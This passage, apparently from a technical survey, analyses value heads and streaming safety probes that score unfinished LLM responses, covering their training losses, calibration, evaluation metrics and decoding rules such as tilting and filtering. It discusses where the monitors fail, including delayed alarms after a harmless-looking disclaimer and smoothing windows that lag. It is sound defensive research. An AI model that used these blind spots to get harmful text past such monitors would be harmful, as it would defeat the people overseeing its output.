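Here q is the probability that the head gives to the wrong label, so confident correct answers contribute little to the loss. The exponent γ is 1 in their setup. The class weight α is 0.3 for safe responses and 0.7 for unsafe ones. A token with a score of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.0008 in a safe response and about 2.0 in an unsafe one. The second loss is roughly 2,600 times the first, compared with 58 times for plain cross-entropy.

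This can help a network learn from scarce examples, but it changes what the network learns. For a prefix with value V, the expected focal loss is

0.3V(1 − p)(−log p) + 0.7(1 − V)p(−log(1 − p)),

and the score p that minimises it is generally not V. The table gives the minimising scores for several values.

| True value | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the class weights alone | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
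| Score with the full focal loss | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The class weights push most scores down, and the factor q pulls them towards the middle. If a prefix has a 90% chance of a safe ending, a head that fits this loss perfectly would give it a score of 0.68. More data would not correct this bias, which may account for some of the calibration error that Einbinder and colleagues measured.

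The distortion preserves the order of the prefixes, because prefixes with higher true values always get higher scores. A developer can therefore reverse it with a lookup table like the one above, or ignore it and choose the threshold from held-out data. The distortion matters when someone reads the score as a probability. For example, a cut-off of 0.5 on this head would reject every candidate with a true value below 0.7. It also matters for tilting, which has no threshold to readjust, so the distorted gaps between scores change the odds of each token.

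### Penalising jumps between tokens

Scores from a head trained token by token can flicker. To steady them, Einbinder and colleagues add a penalty on the difference between neighbouring logits,

0.1 × average of (zₜ₊₁ − zₜ)²,

which they say also improves calibration. Some steadiness is appropriate, since most tokens barely affect how a response will end. Yet real values do jump, as when a model finishes its disclaimer and starts on the instructions.

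Suppose that the value falls in one step from 0.9 to 0.1 and stays there. The logit drops by 4.4, and the squared difference is 19.3. Spreading the same drop over ten tokens reduces the sum of squares to 1.9, so the penalty is lower for a gradual decline. If nothing in the earlier text signalled the change, the decline can only come afterwards. With plain cross-entropy, responses of similar length and the penalty weight of 0.1, the total loss would be lowest when the first four tokens after the drop score 0.41, 0.21, 0.14 and 0.11 instead of 0.1.

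A delay of one or two tokens would hardly affect an operator who reads an alarm, but a decoder that filters token by token needs a low score on the token that causes the drop. With a threshold of 0.3, the decoder in this example would accept that token and start rejecting candidates only at the next step. Focal loss would probably lengthen the delay, because it weakens the training signal towards the correct score.

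The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* smooths its scores more heavily, treating content as harmful only when it predicts harm consistently over consecutive tokens. United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* gives the window as 16 tokens and explains that it stops a momentary spike from raising a false alarm. If the smoothing is a plain average and the logit switches from 2.2 to −2.2, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero. That delay may be acceptable for a monitor that can halt a long answer, since it comes with fewer false alarms. The same window would leave a token-level filter nearly unable to tell candidates apart, because fifteen of the sixteen scores in the average would be the same for every candidate.

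### Concentrating the label on the riskiest tokens

*Constitutional Classifiers++* deals with the harmless openings of unsafe responses by changing how much each token counts. With z as a safety logit, so that low means unsafe, token t receives the weight

wₜ = exp(−zₜ/τ) ÷ Σₛ exp(−zₛ/τ),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The loss is the weighted sum of their cross-entropies. A very small temperature τ puts nearly all the weight on the token with the lowest safety score, and a very large one weights all tokens equally. If four tokens have safety scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 and τ is 1, the last token gets 92% of the weight.

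In an unsafe response, the label therefore applies mostly to the tokens that already look harmful. In a safe response, the weight falls on the tokens that look most harmful, which trains the probe not to react to them. The *Constitutional Classifiers++* abstract calls the smoothing and the weighted loss crucial to its probes' performance.

Ant Group objects that the weights depend on the probe's current scores, which mean nothing at the start of training. A token with a bad score by chance can attract most of the weight and amplify the error. SingProbe's version makes the weights proportional to

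exp(βuₜ/T),

where uₜ is the predicted probability of harm (1 minus the safety score), T is a temperature, and β depends on the spread of the predictions in the batch. It equals their standard deviation divided by a constant, capped at 1. Early in training the predictions are nearly identical, so β is close to 0 and every token counts about equally. The weighting grows stronger as the predictions separate. Since u cannot exceed 1, no token can ever have more than e^(1/T) times the weight of another in the same response, whereas weights based on logits have no such limit.

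Ant Group compared the losses on Ling-3.0-flash with the same data and the same attention block.

| Loss | Average F1, finished responses | Average AUC, individual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, equal weights | 85.4 | 0.923 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* weighting | 86.5 | 0.948 |
| SingProbe's adaptive weighting | 87.3 | 0.948 |

Concentrating the weight clearly improved predictions for individual tokens. Making the weight adaptive added less than one point of F1 and almost nothing to the token score.

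These tests measure detection, however, so a value head should not copy the method that scores best on them. In the small tree of the first section, 125 of the 250 responses that begin with token A are unsafe, so A's value is 0.5. Suppose the weighting gives A a tenth as much weight in the unsafe responses, where worse tokens follow, as in the safe ones. The head would then learn a value of 125 ÷ (125 + 12.5) = 0.91. Ant Group presents this shift as an advantage, because harmless openings then take their label mainly from safe responses. The shift helps a detector, but it removes at least some of the early warning that a value head is meant to give. Some warning may survive, since A would still score below an opening that never leads to harm, but the score would no longer be the probability of a safe response.

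### Token and sentence labels in ShieldHead

ShieldHead leaves the weights alone and corrects the labels. Its network reads the last layer and outputs two probabilities, safe and unsafe, for each token. Xuan and colleagues train it on about 38,000 prompt–response pairs from WildGuardTrain, a public dataset, keeping a tenth of them for validation. The loss has three parts:

loss at the end of the prompt + loss at the end of the response + λ × loss over all tokens.

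The first two use the dataset's own labels and apply only to the last token of the prompt and of the response. The third gives every token the label of the text it belongs to, then gradually revises these labels during training. It keeps a prototype, or typical hidden state, for each class, which it builds from the tokens that the head classifies most confidently. It then moves each token's label towards the class whose prototype is closer to the token's hidden state. For the first 2,000 steps only the prototypes change, because the head's early predictions are unreliable. Later the labels change faster, as the share of the old label kept at each update falls from 98% to 50%.

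With Llama-3.1-8B, the full ShieldHead method had an average F1 score of 81.7 on finished responses. The score fell to 80.0 without the token loss and to 77.6 without the losses at the ends of the prompt and response. With the token loss but no revision of the labels, it was 79.7, no better than without the token loss. So copying labels to tokens without revising them didn't help ShieldHead classify finished text. This result doesn't count against copying labels for a value head, because a value head has a different target.

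There is little evidence on how well ShieldHead classifies single tokens. Two annotators labelled 2,694 tokens from 30 prompt–response pairs, and ShieldHead reached an F1 score of 84.7 and an accuracy of 78.0%. But 1,745 of the tokens were unsafe, partly because every token after the first unsafe one in a text also counted as unsafe. Labelling every token unsafe would have given an F1 score of 78.6 and an accuracy of 64.8%. ShieldHead is a good example of a compact detector that needs only ordinary response labels, but its token scores are not estimates of value, because its training labels are revised towards "safe" for harmless-looking tokens regardless of what follows them.

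### Hidden states from decoding and from a single pass

To get hidden states for training, a developer can either record them while the model writes, one token at a time, or feed the finished text through the model in a single pass. The single pass is faster and works with any text. In exact arithmetic, both methods would give identical results, because later tokens don't affect the hidden states of earlier ones. In practice, small differences are normal because software rounds numbers and may use different routines for the two methods.

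HenDav reports a larger discrepancy in *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, the documentation for a released head. The head reads the last layer after the final normalisation and works with value-steer, a plugin that filters tokens inside the serving program vLLM. The states that the plugin computed during decoding had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with those from a single pass. Two vectors with that similarity are about 14 degrees apart, and if they have equal length, the difference between them is about a quarter of that length. HenDav describes this as more than rounding noise and warns that a head trained on single-pass states may classify well yet fail to steer.

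A head can classify responses well but steer decoding poorly because steering tolerates less error. Safe and unsafe responses often differ greatly, so a classifier can tolerate a moderate error in its input. A decoder compares candidates that follow the same prefix, and their values may differ by only a few hundredths. An error that varies between candidates can reverse their order. An error that shifts all the scores together preserves the order but can move every candidate across the threshold, so the filter accepts or rejects them all.

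HenDav's page gives no cause for the gap and no results for a head that failed in this way, and the gap may be specific to this plugin. SingProbe was trained on states from single passes, but it still ranked sampled passages usefully when run on states from live decoding. Those passages were 64 tokens long, though, and differed from one another much more than single tokens do.

A developer can check for the problem by scoring the same responses both ways. This is more informative than the cosine between the states, because a large difference is harmless if it lies in a direction that the head ignores. HenDav avoided the mismatch by recording the states during generation, with the same software that later does the steering. It generated four responses to each of 17,008 prompts and had about 61,000 left for training after setting some aside for testing. Recording the states requires no extra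 pass through the model, but it uses a fair amount of disk space. At 4,096 numbers per token and two bytes per number, 61,000 responses of 200 tokens fill about 100 gigabytes for one layer and 300 for three.

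## Testing accuracy on unfinished responses

Researchers usually test a value head by comparing its score partway through a response with the label of the finished text. This measures how well the head separates responses that will end safely from those that won't, but not how well it ranks continuations of the same prefix, which decoding requires.

### Four measures in one example

Suppose that a head has scored 100 half-written responses, and that 86 of them will end safely.

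| Score | Responses | End safely | End unsafely | Share that end safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 78 | 2 | 0.975 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 |

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC-AUC) comes from comparing every safe response with every unsafe one, which gives 86 × 14 = 1,204 pairs. The safe response scores higher in 984 pairs and the same in 196. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (984 + 98) ÷ 1,204 = 0.90.

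Precision and recall depend on a threshold. If every score below 0.5 raises an alarm, there are 20 alarms, and 12 of them are right. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that raise an alarm, here 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86. The head classifies 90 of the 100 responses correctly, but a system that never raised an alarm would classify 86 correctly, because 86 of the responses are safe.

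The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the scores are from the observed frequencies. The usual method puts responses with similar scores into one bin and finds the gap between the bin's average score and the share of its responses that end safely. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

0.80 × 0.175 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.17.

All three scores in the example are too low, but the ECE ignores the direction of each gap. If the developer replaced 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 with 0.975, 0.6 and 0.2, the ECE would drop to zero and the AUC would stay at 0.90. But only the bottom ten responses would still score below 0.5 and raise an alarm, so recall would fall from 0.86 to 0.57. A low ECE is not enough on its own, because a head that gave every response 0.86 would have an ECE of zero but an AUC of 0.5.

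### The value-filtering head, quarter by quarter

Einbinder and colleagues split each test response into four equal parts and average the head's scores over the tokens in each part. They compare that average with the label of the whole response, using a threshold of 0.5 to calculate precision and recall.

| Dataset and measure | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, AUC | 0.952 | 0.957 | 0.953 | 0.962 |
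| HH-RLHF, precision | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HH-RLHF, recall | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| HH-RLHF, ECE | 0.127 | 0.148 | 0.157 | 0.135 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, AUC | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, precision | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, recall | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, ECE | 0.182 | 0.180 | 0.181 | 0.169 |
| BeaverTails, AUC | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.944 | 0.938 |
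| BeaverTails, precision | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| BeaverTails, recall | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| BeaverTails, ECE | 0.163 | 0.204 | 0.198 | 0.178 |

The precision, recall and accuracy figures are consistent with each other only if an alarm means "unsafe". They match test sets of 700 responses for HH-RLHF (89 unsafe), 1,000 for PKU-SafeRLHF (195 unsafe) and 1,000 for BeaverTails (115 unsafe). Accuracy is between 91% and 95% throughout, but calling every response safe would give 87% on HH-RLHF, 81% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 89% on BeaverTails, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the method detects unsafe responses.

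An AUC of 0.95 from the first quarter is a strong result for a small network. But on BeaverTails, the head's first-quarter recall was only 0.53, so it raised no alarm for 54 of the 115 unsafe responses. A different threshold would catch more of them but raise more false alarms.

The measured AUC barely changes as more of the response is written, and on BeaverTails it falls slightly. An exact head would separate the responses better with each quarter, and almost perfectly at the end, because more text should make the forecast easier. With so few unsafe responses, differences of one or two hundredths may well be chance, but AUC doesn't clearly improve on any of the three datasets. One possible reason is that the model usually settles the outcome within a few words, by refusing or starting to comply. Another is that the head relies mostly on the prompt, which stays the same throughout.

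Even in the last quarter, when nearly all the text is there, the head misses 28 of the 89 unsafe responses on HH-RLHF. Some of these may end with harmless text, such as a warning, and the head could misclassify them as safe because it reads one hidden state at a time.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is between 0.13 and 0.20. The focal loss alone could produce errors of that size, since even a perfect fit to it underestimates prefix values of 0.90 to 0.99 by 0.10 to 0.22. Einbinder and colleagues call the calibration broadly stable across positions, which is fair.

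For HH-RLHF they also group the responses by length:

| Length in characters | AUC (95% interval) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 41–483 | 0.985 (0.951–1.000) | 0.146 |
| 484–909 | 0.906 (0.834–0.964) | 0.148 |
| 912–1,404 | 0.918 (0.851–0.970) | 0.173 |
| 1,405–2,061 | 0.918 (0.861–0.960) | 0.146 |

The head separates the shortest responses almost perfectly, possibly because many of them are plain refusals. It does less well on longer ones, though each group has only about 175 responses and the intervals are wide. The first quarter of a response also contains more text when the response is longer. In the longest group it runs up to 515 characters, longer than any full response in the shortest group. A live system can't use quarters, because the final length isn't known while the response is being written.

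### How far the prompt alone can go

Imagine a test set in which half the prompts lead to a safe ending 95% of the time and the other half only 15% of the time. A score that knows only which kind of prompt it has, and ignores every word of the response, would give 0.95 or 0.15 from beginning to end. In 2,000 responses, the expected counts are:

| Score | Responses | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
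| 0.95 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
| 0.15 | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

There are 1,100 × 900 = 990,000 pairs of a safe and an unsafe response. The safe one scores higher in 950 × 850 = 807,500 pairs and ties in 950 × 50 + 150 × 850 = 175,000. The AUC is therefore

(807,500 + 87,500) ÷ 990,000 = 0.90.

At a threshold of 0.5, precision is 0.85 and recall is 0.94. The ECE is zero. If the two rates were 98% and 8%, the AUC would be 0.95, about the same as the value-filtering head's on HH-RLHF.

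A decoder could not use this score to choose between tokens. All candidates for the next token follow the same prompt, so they get the same score. A filter would accept or reject all of them, and tilting would multiply all their probabilities by the same factor, which cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

Anyone testing a head should therefore report how accurately safety can be predicted from the prompt alone. Einbinder and colleagues do not report this baseline for their head or test how well it ranks candidates that share a prefix. Their head clearly uses information beyond the prompt, because filtering with it makes free generation safer, which a prompt-only score could not do. But the AUC doesn't show how much that information improves its predictions. The baseline would be easy to add by using the head's score at the end of the prompt for the whole response.

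### SingProbe's forecasting test

Ant Group also ran one test of SingProbe, a detector, as a forecaster. The test used 500 pairs of a query and the opening of a response. Annotators had marked every opening as safe, though 350 came from unsafe examples and 150 from safe ones. The researchers recorded SingProbe's score at the last token of each opening. Ling-3.0-flash, the model whose hidden states the probe reads, then wrote eight continuations of each opening, and a separate guard model, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, judged all 4,000 finished responses.

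About 12% of the responses were unsafe. When Ant Group grouped the openings by SingProbe's risk score, the unsafe share rose from about 2% in the lowest-risk group through 8%, 14%, 16% and 20% to 43% in the highest. The value, or chance of a safe ending, therefore fell from about 0.98 to 0.57.

This is good evidence of forecasting because the labels come from new continuations generated by the base model rather than from the endings in a dataset. SingProbe still seems to give useful early warning despite its weighted loss.

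Ant Group argues that the trend can't be a reaction to harmful content that has already appeared, because every opening was safe. This rules out harmful content in the response, but not in the query. The 500 openings follow different queries, and the test doesn't control for them. Part of the rise could come from the probe distinguishing openings taken from safe examples from those taken from unsafe ones. If the 150 openings from safe examples never led to harm, the other 350 would lead to harm 17% of the time on average. That is well below 43%, but some dangerous queries get harmful answers far more often than others, and the probe may detect which ones. SingProbe has separate outputs for the query's intent, which could have served as a baseline.

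The published trend also consists of group averages. It shows that openings with worse scores are riskier on average, but it doesn't include an AUC or show how often the score ranks two individual openings correctly. In a further experiment, the probe chooses between 64-token continuations of the same openings, which is closer to what a decoder does.

### SingStreamBench and FineHarm

SingStreamBench, Ant Group's benchmark for detectors, has six tiers.

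| Tier | Query | Response | Weakness that it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Poor results on ordinary examples |
| 1 | Unsafe | Safe refusal | Alarms caused by the query |
| 2 | Original | Safe opening, continued safely | Alarms caused by the opening |
| 3 | Original | Safe background or disclaimer, then harm | Late alarms after a reassuring start |
| 4 | Background text, then the original query | Original unsafe response | Confusion from a long query |
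| 5 | One unsafe question among safe ones | Safe text, then harm | Both a complex query and a long safe start |

Three large models had to give every starting example the same label. One of them, Kimi-K2.6, then read each response a sentence at a time to find where the harm begins. The benchmark has a manually checked core set and a larger version, SingStreamBench-Full, with 2,428 examples.

FineHarm, an earlier dataset, labels individual tokens. According to Ant Group, a language model first labelled whole sentences, and a rule then marked the content words in the harmful ones. Ant Group inspected these labels and found them very noisy. It also objects to labelling individual tokens at all, because a word is often harmful only in context.

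The table gives the AUC for individual tokens. All but the first detector use hidden states from Ling-3.0-flash.

| Detector | SingStreamBench | SingStreamBench-Full | FineHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict mode | 0.868 | 0.845 | 0.955 |
| Cross-entropy, equal weights | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* weighting | 0.953 | 0.934 | 0.956 |
| SingProbe | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.955 |

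All nine detectors that Ant Group tested score almost the same on FineHarm, between 0.946 and 0.957, but they range from 0.868 to 0.960 on SingStreamBench. Noisy labels may be one cause of the narrow range on FineHarm. Another may be that, as Ant Group points out, harm begins near the start of most unsafe responses in existing safety data, so a detector that only reacts to a dangerous query gets most tokens right. SingStreamBench has more examples where reacting only to the query gives wrong results. SingProbe's lead there may also be partly due to the same team having designed the probe and the benchmark.

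A high AUC for whole responses doesn't guarantee a high AUC for individual tokens. Kelp, another method that reads hidden states, had the highest average AUC for whole responses (0.991), which are scored by their riskiest token. Its average AUC for individual tokens was 0.919, the lowest of the methods that read hidden states.

These token results all measure the detection of harm that is already present, so they are a poor guide to choosing a value head. Tier 2 could still be useful for testing one. Its safe continuations start from openings that lead to harm in other examples, so a tester could pair a safe and an unsafe continuation of the same opening and check whether the head scores the safe one higher. But other models wrote the continuations, and the unsafe one soon contains visible harm, so this test would be easier than the decoder's task.

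### Ranking continuations of the same prefix

The best evidence on this harder task comes from reinforcement learning for mathematics. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method, uses a critic, a network that predicts from an unfinished solution whether the final answer will be correct. Its target is the value as defined here, with "correct" in place of "safe". The critic is usually a complete language model with a single output, so it has far more capacity than a small head on another model's hidden states.

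In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested the critic of DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, a set of competition problems. They sampled five possible next steps from the same unfinished solution and estimated the true value of each from 256 rollouts. For most of training, the critic picked the best of the five at close to the chance rate of 20%, and it improved only slightly later. Yet the critics in the study looked well trained by the standard measure, explained variance. Their predictions accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in outcomes.

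Most steps in these solutions hardly change the chance of success, but the five steps differed enough to rank, and the critic missed the differences. Averages over a small number of fresh rollouts, which Kazemnejad and colleagues propose as a replacement for the critic, picked the best step with high accuracy on the same test. The critic's errors also grew later in the solution. The researchers suspect that it had memorised the early steps, which resemble its training data, and could not generalise to the more varied text that follows.

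The language model changed during training, so what that critic had to predict kept changing too. A value head for a fixed base model doesn't have this problem. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) removed it in *Bringing Value Models Back* by freezing Qwen3-8B-Base, the model that writes the solutions, and training critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. They tuned each size separately and trained it with ten random seeds. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones, and results varied sharply from seed to seed. The study also includes a kind of baseline that the safety papers lack, which predicts the average reward of eight attempts for every prefix.

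Shan and colleagues argue that a single pass through a network, however large, may be too little computation to predict some values. They therefore have the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a score, and report that it then ranks candidate steps more reliably. The theoretical part of their argument concerns worst cases, and predicting a refusal may be much easier than predicting the outcome of a proof. This critic is also of little use in a token filter, because writing out reasoning for every candidate would take far too long, and its whole-number scores from 0 to 10 are too coarse for candidates whose values differ by a few hundredths.

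*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly the prompt effect in the worked example. The study used a trained critic to score 1,024 solutions, eight for each of 128 problems, cut off at different lengths. After 256 tokens the AUC was 0.958, close to the safety head's first-quarter figures. But when Li and colleagues compared only attempts at the same problem, the AUC at that point was near 0.5, so the early scores mainly reflected which problems were hard. The same-problem AUC rose with more text, reaching 0.84 after 4,096 tokens. A critic can therefore learn more than the difficulty of the problem, but the overall AUC doesn't show how much text it needs before it can tell attempts apart.

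They also tested the simple rule that shorter solutions are more often right. For finished solutions to the same problem, the rule had an AUC of 0.583, compared with 0.842 for the best critic. The critic itself gave longer attempts lower scores than shorter ones at the same problem with the same outcome. Safety tests also need a comparison with a length rule, because refusals are short and a head may learn to rely on length.

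*Unlocking the Critic* also shows that a critic can rank solutions well without being well calibrated. All nine versions of the critic ranked solutions well, but the threshold that best separated right from wrong solutions ranged from 0.462 to 1.082, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

*Trust the Critic More* (2026) directly measures the error at a single prefix. It takes one prefix from each of 256 problems, samples 16 continuations of each, and compares the critic's value with the average result. The mean absolute error is 0.211. Some of this is noise in the average, whose standard error is 0.125 at a value of 0.5, but errors of that size would be much larger than the differences in value between most next tokens. The study also compares continuations of the same prefix after up to 10,000 more tokens. The critic's estimates of which continuations were better than average had a correlation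 of 0.388 with the actual results. Even exact values would have a correlation below 1, because a single outcome is partly luck. However, for continuations that had already finished, the study used the true result in place of the critic's estimate, which probably raised the correlation.

A critic may also react too late. In preliminary experiments, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the critic's value did not fall at the step where an error occurred, even though the error later led to a contradiction. The paper attributes this to the critic predicting final success rather than the correctness of the current step. That explanation is incomplete, because an exact prediction of final success would also fall at an error that usually ruins the solution. Either the model often recovers from errors like those in the experiments, or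 the critic does not detect them. The paper illustrates the pattern with two examples, so it is unclear how common it is. A filter with this delay would accept the harmful turn and then reject whatever follows.

None of these studies concerns safety. Safety may well be easier to predict at the moments that matter most, since the difference between starting to refuse and starting to comply is far more obvious than a wrong step in algebra. But until someone tests a safety head on candidates that share a prefix, a high AUC across prompts is weak evidence that the head can rank those candidates.

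### A test protocol

Developers could measure a value head's accuracy on unfinished responses by adding three things to the usual test: held-out prompts, responses from the base model itself, and hidden states recorded during decoding. It would also help to use a different judge from the one that labelled the training data, since otherwise the head's predictions would be scored as correct when they repeat that judge's mistakes.

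**Prompt-only baseline.** A test should sample 24 responses to each held-out prompt, as Einbinder and colleagues do for training on HH-RLHF, and compare the head's AUC at several points in the response with the AUC of its score at the end of the prompt. It should then compute the AUC again using only pairs of a safe and an unsafe response to the same prompt. A prompt-only score gets exactly 0.5 on this second measure, whatever its overall AUC. Prompts whose responses all have the same label drop out, so the test set must include enough prompts with both safe and unsafe responses. Response length is another useful baseline.

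To test **same-prefix ranking**, an evaluator can take a few hundred prefixes, draw five different next tokens for each from the base model, and run several rollouts from every candidate. One rollout per candidate is not enough. In an example from Einbinder and colleagues, the base model and the filtered decoder begin an answer about Molotov cocktails with the same words. The base model then refers to "other destructive devices" and stays safe, while the filtered response refers to "illegal or dangerous items" and goes on to describe how the device is made. This suggests a ranking error but doesn't establish one, because the filtered wording might have had the higher value and ended badly by chance.

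The number of rollouts needed depends on the difference the test has to detect. If the gap is to be twice its standard error, telling a value of 0.9 from 0.5 takes about nine rollouts per candidate, while telling 0.80 from 0.75 takes about 560. It therefore makes sense to choose prefixes near the point where safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt diverge, and to use perhaps 64 rollouts per candidate. With 200 prefixes and five candidates for each, the test needs 64,000 rollouts, about half the number of responses in the HH-RLHF training set.

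The most useful result is the average value of the candidate the head ranks first, minus the average value of all five candidates. A score based only on the prompt gains nothing on this measure. The tester should compare the head's gain with the best possible gain, using half of the rollouts to pick the best candidate and the other half to measure its value. Using the same rollouts for both would overstate the best possible gain, because some candidates would look best by luck.

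**Calibration by position.** A good calibration test takes the scores at fixed token counts, such as 1, 8, 32 and 128, and compares them with the share of responses still running at that point that end safely. It reports whether the scores are too high or too low as well as the ECE. Fixed positions are better than quarters of the response because a live system has the token count but not the final length, and because they expose a head that ignores the response. If half the responses to a prompt are 50-token refusals and half are 200-token harmful answers, a constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated in every quarter, since every response contributes to every quarter. After 128 tokens, only the harmful answers are still running, so the correct score is 0.

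## Using the score to choose or change the next token

A decoder can use a value head in two ways. It can score several possible next tokens and favour those with higher values, or it can edit the hidden state from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. Most published methods choose among tokens, and an example with four possible tokens is small enough to run each of their rules by hand:

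| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Value after the token | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The value of the prefix is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.7025. In the formulas below, p(z) is the base probability of token z, V(z) is the value after it, and q(z) is the probability that the steered decoder gives it. The values are exact here, and the effect of errors in them comes later.

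### Tilting

Tilting multiplies each probability by an exponential of the value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q(z) = p(z)e^(λV(z)) ÷ Σ p(z′)e^(λV(z′)).

This is the token-level rule in Controlled Decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues. The strength λ sets how far the decoder moves from the base model, and λ = 0 leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. With λ = 2, the four probabilities become 0.6796, 0.2238, 0.0829 and 0.0137, and the average value after the token rises from 0.7025 to 0.785. With λ = 10, they become 0.9678, 0.0289, 0.0032 and 0.00003, and the average rises to 0.890.

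Values lie between 0 and 1, so tilting can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most e^λ, which is about 7.4 for λ = 2. A disastrous token that starts out likely therefore stays fairly likely under a mild tilt. A strong tilt suppresses it but also distorts the choice between safe tokens. For example, two equally likely tokens with values of 0.99 and 0.89 are both quite safe, but λ = 10 shifts the split between them from 50/50 to 73/27.

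The exact formula needs a value for every token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, score only the k most likely tokens and give all the others the average value of those k. With k = 2 and λ = 2, tokens 3 and 4 both get the value 0.75, and the probabilities become 0.6152, 0.2026, 0.1367 and 0.0456. Token 4's probability hardly changes because the decoder did not use that token's own value. With k = 20, as in one of their comparisons, the unscored tokens are seldom likely enough to matter.

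Their value estimator is a separate network, so it can steer a model available only through an API that returns token probabilities. On summarisation, GPT-4 rated the steered summaries better than a PPO-trained model's 60% of the time, and better than the best of 128 sampled summaries 49% of the time.

### Adding the value to the probability

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, add a weighted score to the model's output for each of the k most likely tokens. In the version with a value head and token probabilities, the total is

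s(z) = p(z) + wV(z),

and the decoder takes the token with the highest total. With w = 1 the totals are 1.40, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.15, so it always picks token 1. Any other positive weight gives the same answer here, because token 1 is both the likeliest and the safest. So does w = 0, which is ordinary greedy decoding. ARGS in this form never samples, and turning its weight down to nothing does not bring back the base model's usual behaviour.

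Addition also gives little weight to how unlikely a token is. With w = 1, a token with a probability of 0.001 and a value of 0.95 beats token 2 by 0.951 to 0.900, although it is 300 times less likely under the base model. Tilting with λ = 1 would multiply its odds against token 2 by only 1.4. ARGS avoids choosing nonsense because it considers only the k most likely tokens.

Khanov and colleagues also describe a random version, which samples tokens in proportion to e^(s(z)/τ). If the first term of s(z) is a probability, this works badly at τ = 1. The four tokens get 0.4269, 0.2589, 0.1918 and 0.1223, and the average value drops to 0.638, below the base model's, because the exponential flattens differences between numbers that are all below 1. If the first term is the logarithm of the probability, the same formula at τ = 1 is exactly tilting with λ = w. The paper describes the term only as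 the model's output for the token, so it is unclear which is meant.

In the original experiments, the score came from an external reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on HH-RLHF, Khanov and colleagues raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. The reward rose with the weight w up to a point and then fell, and large weights made responses less coherent with the prompt. Using 40 candidates instead of 10 made little difference. Khanov and colleagues used the same reward model to choose the tokens and to measure the result, so some of the gain may reflect that model's errors.

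### Rejection with a moving target

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, describe CARDS, which draws a candidate from the base model and accepts it with a probability that depends on its score. Their candidates are short passages scored by a reward model. Einbinder and colleagues adapted the rule to single tokens and a value head. The decoder accepts a token with probability

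min(1, e^((V(z) − τ)/β)),

and draws again after a rejection. A token at or above the target τ always passes, and the parameter β sets how quickly the chance falls below it. The target at token t of a response with maximum length T is

τ(t) = τ₀ + (t/T)(r* − τ₀), where τ₀ = (1 − δ)V(x) + δr*.

Here V(x) is the value at the prompt and r* is the decoder's target for the final score. Einbinder and colleagues use δ = 0.7 and β = 0.1.

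With a target of 0.5 in the example, the decoder accepts tokens 1 and 2 whenever it draws them, token 3 with probability e^(−0.5) = 0.61, and token 4 with probability e^(−4) = 0.018. The four tokens then have probabilities 0.5606, 0.3364, 0.1020 and 0.0010, and the average value is 0.752. Raising the target to 0.8 changes the probabilities to 0.9171, 0.0745, 0.0083 and 0.0001, and the average value to 0.874.

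CARDS lies between tilting and filtering. When the target is higher than every value, the acceptance probabilities are proportional to e^(V/β), so the rule is the same as tilting with λ = 1/β, which is 10 here. As β approaches zero, the rule becomes a filter that rejects every token below the target and accepts the rest.

The target rises because longer passages tended to get higher rewards in the original setting. This reason does not apply to an exact value, which does not change on average as the base model generates text. The target also does not always rise. If the prompt has a value of 0.86 and r* is 0.05, the lowest setting that Einbinder and colleagues tested, the target starts at 0.293 and falls.

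### Filtering

Value-filtered decoding removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the rest:

q(z) = p(z) ÷ Z if V(z) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise,

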